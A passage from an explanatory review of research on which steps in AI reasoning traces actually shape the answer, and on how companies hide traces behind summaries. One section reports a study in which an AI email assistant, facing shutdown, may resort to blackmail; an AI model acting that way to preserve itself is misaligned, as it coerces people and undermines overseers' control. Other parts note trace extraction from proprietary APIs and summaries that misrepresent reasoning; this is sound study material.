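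Du and colleagues did not measure this second quantity, because they would have had to decide when two differently worded steps mean the same thing. Bogdan and colleagues try to do this with a filter, but it leaves too little data when a step is very predictable. For the true-or-false expression, it might leave no rollouts to compare.

Another way to study predictable steps is to corrupt them, and *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes doing this and letting the model continue from there. The more often corrupting a step made a successful trace fail, the closer the step's score was to 1. The average score across ten questions was 0.41, so errors in these steps often made the trace fail, though the model also often recovered. The sample is small, and a planted error is a harsher test than an omission, but the result suggests that far more steps can spoil an answer than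 the roughly 2% that noticeably raise or lower its odds.

### Ideas that come back

Resampling can also underestimate a step's effect because the same idea may appear later in the rollout. If the plan to convert to decimal is missing from sentence 13, it may appear at sentence 20 and lead to the same answer. The filter in *Thought Anchors* checks only the replacement sentence, so it would keep this rollout and count it as one without the idea.

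Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, address this by resampling repeatedly. Whenever the idea reappears, they resample from that point, and they count how many rounds it takes for the idea to stop reappearing. They compute importance using only the rollouts in which it never returns. They tested this on four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, in a fictional scenario where an AI email assistant may resort to blackmail after learning that a company plans to shut it down. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important under the original measure. Under the stricter one, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important, while statements about the model's own survival were easy to remove and had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail.

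The stricter measure also has a weakness, because rollouts in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways. For instance, they may be shorter, which gives the idea fewer chances to reappear. Some of the difference in outcomes could come from these other features rather than from the missing idea.

### Narrow evidence at a high cost

Most of these results come from small open models working on math. Bogdan and colleagues used models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and Du and colleagues used models with 1.7 to 8 billion. Bachmann and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and found broadly similar patterns in coding and science questions, although the rises and falls were less erratic in coding. The blackmail study used much larger models but tested them only on blackmail scenarios.

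The choice of problems matters at least as much. Bogdan and colleagues selected questions that the model gets right only some of the time. In the data from Du and colleagues, answers to the hardest competition problems almost always had at least one consequential step, and answers to easier problems were less likely to have one. Everyday questions are probably closer to the easy end for a strong model, so its answers to them may have no consequential step.

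Resampling also takes a lot of compute. At 100 rollouts for each of 144 sentences, an average trace in *Thought Anchors* requires 14,400 continuations. Bachmann and colleagues estimate the number of tokens by multiplying the rollouts per point by the number of points and half the trace length, because an average continuation covers about half the trace. For a trace of 4,208 tokens, this comes to about 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the trace. Du and colleagues use only 50 rollouts per step, but a longer trace of 300 steps would still need 15,000 continuations.

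Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation required the main limitation of the approach and consider it better suited to offline analysis than to real-time monitoring. They expect to reduce the computation by choosing which points to resample. For now, a product that has to summarize every response within seconds can't find the consequential steps this way. Its summarizer would need to identify them from the text or from a signal that takes less computation. Receiver heads take little extra computation, but their correlation with the rollouts is only 0.22, which makes them a poor substitute.

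## Perturbation and deletion experiments: which steps the answer depends on

Resampling rates a step as unimportant if the model would have written it anyway, even when the answer would be wrong without it. Perturbation tests this dependence directly. Researchers change the numbers in one step of a finished trace, or delete the step, and make the model answer again from the altered text. If the answer changes, it depended on that step. If the answer stays the same, either the step didn't matter or something else compensated for the change, as when a trace works out 48 + 27 twice and either calculation can replace the other.

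### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao and colleagues deal with such backups by testing each step twice, once with the earlier text intact and once with the numbers in the earlier text altered. They treat each sentence as a step. To alter a sentence, they shift its numbers by a random amount of one to three in either direction, and if the tested sentence has no numbers, they delete it. They then cut the trace right after the sentence, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gives after its full trace. The True-Thinking Score combines four of these probabilities:

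N = P(answer | earlier text intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier text intact, step altered)

S = P(answer | earlier text altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier text altered, step altered)

score = (|N| + |S|) ÷ 2

N measures necessity and S measures sufficiency. Suppose the tested step is the second calculation of 48 + 27, and the model gives these probabilities for 75:

| | Step intact | Step altered | Difference |
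|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier text intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Earlier text altered | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The score is (0.04 + 0.70) ÷ 2 = 0.37. A test that used only the intact text would give 0.04 and make the calculation look almost useless. The formula ignores signs, so a step that pushes the model away from its eventual answer can score as high as one that pushes it towards that answer.

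Because the score is an average, a step that is sufficient but not at all necessary can't score above 0.5. A score above 0.7 means that both effects are larger than 0.4. Zhao and colleagues focus on steps that score 0.005 or less. For these steps, the two effects on the answer's probability add up to at most one percentage point.

On AIME competition problems, steps from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored about 0.03 on average, with 6.4% scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Larger models tended to have fewer steps with almost no effect, but they still had many. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for the much smaller Nemotron3-Super-120B.

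Most of these low-scoring steps were calculations. Some were self-checks, including one in a problem about an octagon cut from a 10-inch square. The model works out a side of 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", repeats the calculation with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every step of that check scored below 0.005. But only about 12% of the 7-billion-parameter model's self-checks and 21% of a smaller Nemotron model's scored this low, so most had some measurable effect.

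### Does the score measure what the model uses?

Zhao and colleagues checked the score against the model's internal activations. They computed the difference between the average activations for very high-scoring steps and for steps that scored zero. They then added this difference to the activations for altered steps that the model had ignored, still answering correctly. On one set of competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the planted error and changed its answer in 55% of cases, compared with 4% when they added a random vector of the same size. The effect was weaker in a model built on Llama (17.6% against 3.5%). The score therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how the model processes steps.

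Like any test that forces an immediate answer, it can still give a score close to zero to a step that sets up everything after it, because early in a hard problem the model may be unable to give its eventual answer whether or not the step is intact. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* let the model continue reasoning after the damage and found an average score of 0.41. That experiment was small and used a different scoring rule, but the gap from 0.03 is large enough to suggest that forcing an immediate answer understates how much the steps matter.

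### Deleting half the trace

Testing one step at a time can't show whether a whole group of steps is dispensable, because the steps may duplicate one another. Zhao and colleagues therefore ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's MATH traces, deleted many at once and asked the model to answer from what remained. The model kept most of its accuracy when they deleted the lowest-ranked half, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted high-ranked steps.

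They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 of its own MATH traces with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. The table compares the trained model with the model before this training and with two other ways of training a model to write less. TokenSkip trains on traces from which a separate language model has removed the less important words. The other method trains on short traces that the model wrote after seeing concise examples.

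| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| Concise examples | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |
| Lowest-scoring half removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |

The pruned traces shortened the model's MATH reasoning by a third, from 732 tokens to 488, with no loss of accuracy. The current version of the paper's abstract still gives the reduction as 66%, but that is roughly the share that remained. The 11-point gain on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, is harder to interpret because an accuracy of 76% is low for a model of this size, and some of the gain could come from the model stating its answers more consistently.

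A model that can learn to do without certain steps may still have used them when it wrote the original trace. Zhao and colleagues make this point about other pruning methods, but it also applies to their own training result. That result shows that the model can learn to reach the answer in fewer steps, which is useful for saving computation, but a summarizer can't use it to identify which steps the model originally used.

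### Necessary and sufficient causes

Yu and colleagues prune traces by a different measure, the probability of necessary and sufficient cause, which they adapt from Judea Pearl's work. For each step, this is the probability that the trace gives the correct answer as written but would not give it with a different step in that position.

They start only from traces that reach the correct answer. For each step, a model writes a replacement and then the rest of the trace, and both must differ in meaning from the original. A second model judges whether each new trace is valid, looking at its logic as well as its answer. The estimate is then:

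probability of necessary and sufficient cause ≈ 1 − average validity of the new traces

If 3 of 10 new traces are valid, the step scores 0.7. The procedure goes through the trace in order and drops every step that scores below a chosen threshold. It combines perturbation and resampling, because the model can try to recover after the step is removed.

Pruning reduced the average length of DeepSeek-R1's traces by 74% on MATH-500 (from 829 to 215 tokens) and by 46% on the harder AIME problems (from 3,053 to 1,639 tokens), so traces for harder problems seem to contain less that can be removed. Accuracy rose on both sets, including from 79.2% to 92.6% on AIME. But the procedure uses the correct answer as an input, so the gain doesn't show whether pruning would improve accuracy when the answer is unknown.

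Training on pruned traces gives a better test, since the trained model has to answer new questions by itself. Yu and colleagues trained three small reasoning models on 1,229 pruned traces. On MATH-500, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model then wrote 37% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 76.4% to 78.2%. Training it on the unpruned versions instead raised accuracy to 81.6% but did not shorten its reasoning. For Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the unpruned traces lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 59.8%, while the pruned ones raised it slightly above 85.8% and cut tokens by 41%.

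Counting steps can exaggerate these savings. On a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the DeepSeek model's traces shrank from 21.4 steps to 10.3, but only from 751 tokens to 740, because each step was about twice as long.

Zhao and colleagues object that this measure always leaves the earlier steps intact, so it identifies necessary steps but misses those that could support the answer on their own, such as a repeated sum. Ignoring these steps makes sense when producing short training examples, but not when checking whether the model relied on them.

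### The last word

Perturbation experiments may find where a trace states its answer instead of the steps that produced it. Garcia makes this objection using worked solutions to GSM8K problems that end with a line such as "The answer is 24". A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered correctly 97% of the time when it read an intact solution and 6% when it saw only the question. Corrupting the first or middle third of the solution had no effect, but corrupting the last third reduced accuracy to 21%.

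Most of the damage disappeared once Garcia removed the closing line, and the middle third became the most sensitive part, with a loss of 6 points. The earlier result therefore doesn't show that the answer depends mostly on the last steps. In a separate set of problems whose solutions never stated the answer, another small model was most sensitive to the first third, which defined the quantities that the later steps used.

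Garcia then varied the reasoning and the closing line independently. The table shows how often two models gave the correct answer.

| Reasoning | Closing line | Qwen 2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Corrupted | Correct | 95% | 99% |
| Correct | Wrong | 40% | 35% |
| Corrupted | Wrong | 2% | 5% |

Corrupting the reasoning lowered accuracy by at most 5 points when the closing line was correct. Garcia concludes that the models mainly follow the stated answer, but the lower half of the table shows that they also use the reasoning. When the closing line was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy by 38 points in one model and about 31 in the other.

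The position of the stated answer also matters. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave a wrong answer 59% of the time when that answer ended an otherwise correct solution, but only 2% of the time when it appeared in a header above the question. The 3-billion-parameter model followed wrong closing lines about as often in solutions it had generated itself as in solutions written by someone else.

The objection is weaker for some larger models. In the same test, Qwen 2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the wrong closing line 6% and 1% of the time. Size is not the only factor, since Qwen3-14B followed it 48% of the time. Replacing the closing line with a neutral sentence also lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on undamaged solutions from 61% to 27%. Garcia's comparison for that model therefore uses only the 76 of 300 problems that it solved both with and without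 the closing line. On those, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97 points with the closing line and 11 without it.

Writing out the steps helped the 3-billion-parameter model, even though it could largely ignore them when it read a finished solution with the answer at the end. When Garcia stopped the model partway through its own solutions, it was right 2% of the time after one step and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it finished.

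This objection applies only partly to the True-Thinking Score. Zhao and colleagues cut the trace after the tested step, so a closing line can't influence the result. But a step that states the answer would probably score high, because altering its numbers alters the answer the model has just read. Some of the 6.4% of steps that scored above 0.3 may state the answer. Similarly, removing the highest-scoring steps in the deletion test could lower accuracy by removing the stated answer. Masking every statement of the answer before scoring and deleting steps would show how much of the pattern remains.

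### Text written after the model has settled

If a model has settled on an answer internally, damaging the text that follows should have little effect on the answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to translate the model's internal activations into word probabilities. They counted the model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the trace had already stated that answer.

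The two matched on 61.9% of steps, averaged across nine models and seven sets of problems. The match rate depended heavily on the task, ranging from 4% for one model on a planning task to 92% for another on knowledge-heavy questions. In 58.0% of the mismatches that their detectors flagged, the internal reading hardly changed, which they interpret as the model continuing to write after it had decided. These figures have two weaknesses. A model that has settled on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted, and the five categories of mismatch overlap. In one large sample, 68.4% of the mismatched steps fit more than one category.

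The interventions are more informative. In one, Li and colleagues replaced a flagged step with text of the same length from another problem's trace and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. It fell by about 2 points when they replaced a nearby step or a random one instead. They conclude that the model ignored the flagged steps when it first wrote the trace. But the rest of the trace was still there, including any statement of the answer, so Garcia's objection applies. The drop was small even for random steps, which suggests that the surrounding text made up for most of the damage.

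In another test, they cut the trace at a flagged step and made the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than with a cut one or two steps away. The advantage was about 8 points on two sets of short logic puzzles, but zero on MATH-500 and on graduate-level science questions. Because the test compares one cut with another, it shows that a flagged step is a relatively safe place to stop on some tasks, but not whether stopping there loses accuracy compared with the full trace.

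When Li and colleagues cut the trace at steps with a large jump in the internal probability of the answer, accuracy was 4.6 points higher than with a nearby cut and 16.1 points higher than with a random one. They had predicted lower accuracy, expecting these steps to be essential because such a jump might reveal reasoning that the text did not spell out. They now suggest that a large jump marks the point where the model finishes committing to its answer.

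A follow-up on 73 traces supports this only in part. Cutting just after the jump gave accuracy 13.7 points higher than cutting nearby, while cutting just before it made no clear difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the text after the jump is redundant. But only the later cut keeps the step containing the jump, so the same result would appear if that step contributed to the answer. A jump in confidence may show a summarizer where later text starts to matter less, but it doesn't identify the step that made the answer possible.

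### Why the three methods rank steps differently

Truncation, resampling and perturbation can each pick a different step in the same short trace. Suppose a model has to find how many tickets someone bought, and it writes four steps:

1. I'll set up an equation.
2. 3x + 5 = 50.
3. So x = 15.
4. The answer is 15.

Truncation would probably show that the answer depends on step 3, because a model forced to answer before then might guess wrongly. Resampling would point to step 1 if the model often tries trial and error instead and fails, but nearly always succeeds after choosing an equation. Perturbing the finished trace could point to step 4, because a small model that reads "The answer is 17" may answer 17. Deleting step 1 would change nothing, because the equation is written below it.

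| Method | What the model does after the change | Steps it tends to favor | Steps it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Answers at once | Results that make the answer available | Plans that help only later |
| Resampling | Writes the rest again | Choices the model might not have made | Steps it would have written anyway |
| Perturbation | Answers from the altered text | Statements of the answer and numbers that lead directly to it | Plans already carried out, and steps with a backup |

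The measures in this section combine these methods, and what each measure can miss depends on the combination. The True-Thinking Score alters a step and then forces an answer, so it can overlook early plans, just as truncation does. The measure used by Yu and colleagues lets the model rewrite the rest of the trace, so it can give a low score to a calculation that the model easily replaces with another.

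The methods differ on where the important steps are. Cutting off the last part of a trace usually has little effect on the answer, whereas the True-Thinking Score tends to be higher for later steps. With all of the methods, a few steps have large measured effects and most have very small ones.

For truncation and resampling, some of that agreement follows from arithmetic, because the changes in probability along a trace can't add up to more than 1. Perturbation scores have no such limit. In a chain of ten multiplications where each uses the previous result, changing any of them could change the answer, so all ten could score high. The low scores that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore stronger evidence that effects are concentrated in a few steps, although immediate answers probably exaggerate the concentration.

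## Prediction experiments: whether important steps can be recognised

If only a few steps in a trace matter, a summarizer has to find them before it can build a summary around them. Rollouts take too long for a product that summarizes every response, so the summarizer would have to recognize the steps from their wording or from another signal, such as the reasoning model's internal activations.

### Asking a model to rate each step

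Du and colleagues tested whether models can identify consequential steps from the text alone. They gave four Qwen models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, a math question, its correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and asked each model to estimate the step's advantage. They compared these estimates with the steps they had labeled consequential using rollouts. The responses came mainly from Qwen3-1.7B with thinking mode off, where about 1.8% of steps are consequential.

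Accuracy is a poor measure for something this rare, because labelling every step unimportant would be right 98% of the time. The researchers instead ranked the steps by the judge's ratings and measured the area under the precision-recall curve. At each consequential step in the ranked list, precision is the share of steps up to and including that one that are consequential. The area is roughly the average of these precisions. If there are two consequential steps and the judge ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.018.

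Even a perfect reader would not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some errors. To estimate a realistic maximum, Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half and tested how well one half predicted the labels from the other half. This noise ceiling was about 0.6.

The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065, more than three times the chance level but about a ninth of the ceiling. The smallest judge scored 0.021, close to chance, so a much larger model might do better. All four judges scored at about chance when the researchers instead asked for the probability of reaching the final answer after each step and calculated the advantage from the differences.

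### Training a model to find them

Du and colleagues then trained the same four models as critics, using rollout results from roughly 1,200 responses. The critics predicted the value at each point, and the researchers calculated each step's advantage from those predictions. The table shows the critics' results on responses that ended in wrong and correct answers. The precision rows cover the 0.5% of steps that the critics ranked highest, on problems from the same sources as the training data.

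| Measure | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, critics | 0.28–0.30 | 0.065–0.10 |
| Area under the curve, noise ceiling | about 0.6 | 0.51–0.64 |
| Precision in the top 0.5%, critics | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Precision in the top 0.5%, noise ceiling | about 61% | 72% |

For wrong answers, the critics' most confident choices were about as good as the noise in the labels allowed. For correct answers, at least 84% of those choices were not consequential, so an extract built from them would consist mostly of steps that made little difference to the odds of the answer. Precision on correct answers was somewhat better on AMC 23, a competition the critics had not trained on, but still only 18–29%.

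Larger critics did little better than small ones. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that the text holds little usable information about advantage in correct responses. This is plausible because advantage depends on what else the model might have written at that point, and the text shows only what it did write. But the critics were trained on only 1,200 responses, so more data might help.

The critics did even worse on traces written with thinking mode on, which are closer to what products summarize. They scored 0.037–0.066 on problems from their training source, against a ceiling of about 0.3.

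### Why wrong answers are easier

Du and colleagues warn that critics may do well on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer. A critic can recognize that step without understanding where the reasoning failed. An obvious mistake may also be easier to spot than the insight behind a correct solution. Scoring the critics again without the final-answer steps would help separate these explanations.

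The critics and judges were also given the correct answer in their prompt, which a product's summarizer doesn't have. They could compare it with the response to work out whether the response had gone wrong. Without the correct answer, a summarizer can't tell which of its traces belong to the easier group.

### Human readers

People also find it hard to tell how one step depends on another. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on easy math problems. In each of 50 questions, participants saw a target sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. The most popular choice was right on 40% of the questions.

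One trace was about a man who runs 60-meter sprints, and the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the earlier sentence giving that distance would be a natural choice. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began its next sentence instead with "So first, maybe I should find".

This example also shows a weakness of the test, which asked participants to predict a change in the next sentence rather than find the steps that affect the answer. Removing the filler sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the problems were so easy that the models solved all of them. The results are therefore better evidence that readers misjudge links between sentences than that they would choose the wrong steps for a summary.

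### Reading activations instead of text

A company that runs its own model can also look at the model's activations. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compared activations with text on math traces from five open models. It counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the correct answer without that step. This definition is closer to necessity than to advantage, and it counts many more steps as important.

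To find these steps, they kept only the part of each trace that the model needed to reach the answer and removed steps that gave the answer away. They then tried deleting the remaining steps one at a time. A step stayed deleted if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and still assigned the shortened trace a fairly high probability. The order of deletion matters when some steps duplicate others. With a good ranking, the least useful steps are deleted first and the final text is shorter.

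They tried three orders on five models and two sets of problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model than the judges above, ranked the steps by reading them. Its order left 31% to 43% of the steps and did worse than a random order in all ten comparisons. A ranking based on the model's internal signals beat the random order in nine of the ten, usually by two to four percentage points.

Nikankin and colleagues also trained probes on the activations to classify steps as important or removable. The probes were right at least 80% of the time on a set where guessing would give 50%, while Gemini was right at most 60% of the time. The probes used only the text up to and including the step. Without the earlier text, their accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

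This comparison favors the probes because they trained on labeled examples and Gemini had none. The labels also came from the ranking based on the model's internal signals, although the researchers repeated the test with other labels as a check.

They conclude that text alone is probably not enough, but another of their results suggests otherwise. A probe could also predict which steps were important to one model from the activations of a different model that had processed the same trace. The second model had only the text, so the text must contain much of the information. Prompting may be a poor way to extract it, and a summarizer with a trained probe might do better. The problem of advantage would remain, since the critics were also trained and did poorly on correct answers.

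*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much each part of a trace affects the probability of the text that follows. Its method, AttriCoT, takes far less computation than rollouts because the number of passes through the model is proportional to the number of parts. Across five datasets and four reasoning models, its results matched the models' behavior better than those of alternative methods. But it requires running the reasoning model and reading its token probabilities, so a summarizer that receives only text can't use it.

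### Finding where the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues trained probes for a narrower task, detecting from the activations whether the model had settled on its final answer. At each sentence, a probe predicts whether the model has no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. After two "final" predictions in a row, it signals that the model has settled. The researchers trained the probes on MATH-500 and also tested them on the three other problem sets from their truncation experiments.

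| Model | Problems | Detected | Fired early | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Other sets | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Other sets | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other sets | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% |

The detection rates overstate how precisely the probes locate the boundary. The paper defines detection as firing at the boundary or shortly after it, but the detected, early and missed rates add up to about 100% in most rows, so late firings seem to count as detections too. The probes fired exactly at the boundary in at most 27% of traces, and in only 4% for Qwen3-14B on MATH-500. The figures for Gemma 4 on MATH-500 are also uncertain, because an appendix gives different figures (95% detected, 5% early and none missed).

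Finding where the answer settles is easier than ranking every step. Once the answer settles, the signal persists, so the probe has many sentences in which to detect it. To rank the steps, a probe would have to separate each step's effect from those of its neighbors. The probe was also trained on forced answers, so it misses the same steps they do, such as plans that help only later.

### When the text lags behind the model

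Boppana and colleagues compared a probe with a reader as each trace progressed. The probe predicted which of four multiple-choice options the model would eventually choose. The reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the trace so far and either named the answer the text pointed to or said there wasn't enough to tell.

Like forced answers, the probe was highly accurate from the start on MMLU-Redux, but the text monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means that they improved at the same rate. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty mattered less for that model. Smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1 also showed a smaller gap between the probe and the monitor, especially early in the trace.

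Part of this gap comes from the monitor's instructions. The researchers let the monitor withhold an answer so that it wouldn't solve the question itself. It therefore can't be right until the text points to an option, whereas the probe can be right as soon as the model has read the question.

The gap still matters for summaries. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order". It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the eventual answer was over 90% throughout. A summary stating that the model had compared the options before choosing would describe the text accurately but suggest that the comparison had decided the answer.

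Expressions of doubt partly indicate whether a trace contains real uncertainty. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU-Redux traces, Boppana and colleagues found 0.045 reconsiderations, realizations and backtracks per step when the probe was less confident, compared with 0.020 when it was at least 90% confident throughout. But these expressions did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's confidence. Reconsiderations tended to come after such changes in these DeepSeek-R1 traces, whereas gpt-oss-120b's doubts and realizations tended to come before them. A summarizer could treat frequent doubts as a sign that the question was hard for the model, but could not use them to find the step that changed its answer.

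Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, found a similar split between easy and hard cases when Qwen3-4B judged whether requests were safe. They inserted flawed reasoning halfway through the traces and tracked an internal signal associated with safety. The signal soon recovered in easy cases but stayed altered in hard ones. However, they had defined hard cases as those where flawed reasoning hurt the model's performance, so some difference was to be expected.

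### Correct answers with invalid working

A reader who can't tell which steps affected the model's answer might still judge the model's reliability by checking whether the written reasoning supports that answer. Ordinary traces are hard to check automatically, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, which generates artificial grade-school math problems and records each quantity in a problem along with the other quantities needed to calculate it.

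They trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid solutions with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on problems with up to 23 operations. A program applied four checks to each trace:

- The trace defines every quantity before using it.
- Each step uses the inputs that the problem requires.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The trace ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

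The table shows how often correct answers came with invalid traces, meaning traces that failed at least one check. The last row gives the share of those invalid traces that had no errors in form or arithmetic and failed only when compared with the problem.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Correct answers with invalid working | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
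| Invalid traces that failed only against the problem | 95% | 78% | 51% |

At 23 operations, nearly a third of the correct answers had invalid working, and a reader who checked only the trace's consistency and arithmetic would have missed half of those cases. Almost all of the missed errors were steps that used the wrong inputs. In one problem, the number of organs in each manatee is the number of salivary glands, 21, plus the number of ilea, 18. The number of manatees in each salt marsh is also 21, so a step that added the manatees to the ilea would get the right number from the wrong quantity. A summary that said only "added 21 and 18" would hide the error by leaving out which quantities were added.

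Some of the correct answers may be luck, because all answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22 and always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time. The models have only 124 million parameters, and Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their figures to frontier systems. The trend is more relevant than the percentages. The working was almost always valid on problems like those in training and became less reliable on longer ones, so checking a sample of easy traces could give false confidence about hard ones.

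Written working can also help a model when nobody could follow it. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions with the words and numbers scrambled in the first 30% of sentences. The model learned to write scrambled text, and none of its traces passed the checks. It still solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without any working.

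## Deployed products: what users are shown and why

OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning traces in 2024, before most of the experiments on decisive steps appeared. Anthropic and Google now withhold theirs too, and all three companies offer summaries instead. Their stated reasons mostly concern competitors, misuse and training, and few depend on how many steps affect the answer.

### What each company returns

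Developers usually use these models through an API, an interface that sends the model's output to their own software. The table shows what reasoning text the software receives, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's guide to its Gemini 2.5 and 3 models.

| Company | Documentation as of | Default | On request |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 November 2026 | No reasoning text | A summary, with "auto", "concise" and "detailed" settings |
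| Anthropic | 25 November 2026 | No reasoning text on the newest models, a summary on older ones | A summary, or only short progress updates |
| Google | 6 September 2026 | No reasoning text | A summary, either in one piece or in installments |

No setting returns the raw trace. Some recent Claude models may also refuse to repeat their internal reasoning in the answer. The newest models in the table return no reasoning text by default, so an app's users see a summary only if its developer has asked for one.

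Customers of all three companies pay for the full trace, however much of it they see. In a sample bill in the June 2026 version of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning. Leaving out the summary makes Claude's answer start sooner but doesn't change what Anthropic charges.

A summary can be missing even when a developer asks for one. Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese-language guide, lists several possible causes, including that the model did too little reasoning to summarize. A reply in *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes occasional empty summaries as expected. A missing summary therefore doesn't show that the model answered without reasoning.

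### How the summaries are written

A different model writes the summaries of Claude's reasoning. Claude never receives them and works from its full reasoning in later turns. An error in a summary may therefore be the summarizer's, and the answer may not depend on it. According to *Extended thinking*, Amazon's guide to using Claude through its cloud service, the summarizer follows a prompt that can change. OpenAI refers to different summarizers for different models but doesn't describe how they work.

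None of the three companies claims to select steps by measuring their effect on the answer. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" of the reasoning. Google tells developers in its guide that they can use the summaries to see how the model arrived at its conclusion. That is closer to a claim about what caused the answer, but Google offers no evidence for it there.

The timing also makes such selection unlikely. Anthropic and Google can both send the summary in installments while the model is still reasoning. The early installments arrive before there is a final answer, when it isn't yet possible to tell how much each step will contribute to it. Sending installments may sometimes help the reader. In the base-16 problem, a summary written this way could mention the answer of 20 before the model rejected it, while a summary written at the end might omit it.

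The companies' own examples show how much summaries can vary in usefulness. Anthropic's example asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives every division:

- 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
- 462 = 3 × 147 + 21
- 147 = 7 × 21 + 0

A reader can check the answer, 21, from these three lines. A model that always gets such divisions right might have no step here that affects its answer, so an extract based on measured influence could be empty.

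OpenAI's example asks for the capital of France. Paris appears in the first sentence of the summary, and most of the remaining 60 or so words are about the tone of the reply. The summary is also in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question"), so a reader could mistake it for the trace itself. Both examples come from documentation and may not be typical. OpenAI used the same summary text in June, when the example named GPT-5.5, and in November, when it named GPT-6.2 Astra.

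Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning was more detailed than the summaries the companies provide.

Anthropic's newer models can also write progress updates between actions such as searching or editing a file. In one example, the model writes that it has confirmed the cause of a login failure and is about to edit the file responsible. These updates are meant for the person watching, so they are closer to explanations than to summaries of the trace. But when a developer turns summaries on, both kinds of text arrive in the same format, so a reader can't tell whether a passage condenses the model's reasoning or an update.

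### Open-weight models

Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and read its whole trace. Most experiments in the earlier sections used such models, including DeepSeek-R1, several Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still hide the trace from its customers, but the customers can run the model elsewhere.

Outside researchers can't run the same experiments on the closed models. For rollouts, they need to have the model continue from a chosen point in its trace, but they can't see the trace. To force an answer, they also need to write the start of the response for the model to complete, which Anthropic has not allowed since Claude 4.6. Claims about how few steps matter in these products are therefore based largely on results from other models. The companies could run the tests themselves and publish the results without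 releasing the traces.

### From visible thinking to summaries

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The company deliberately hid the trace, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

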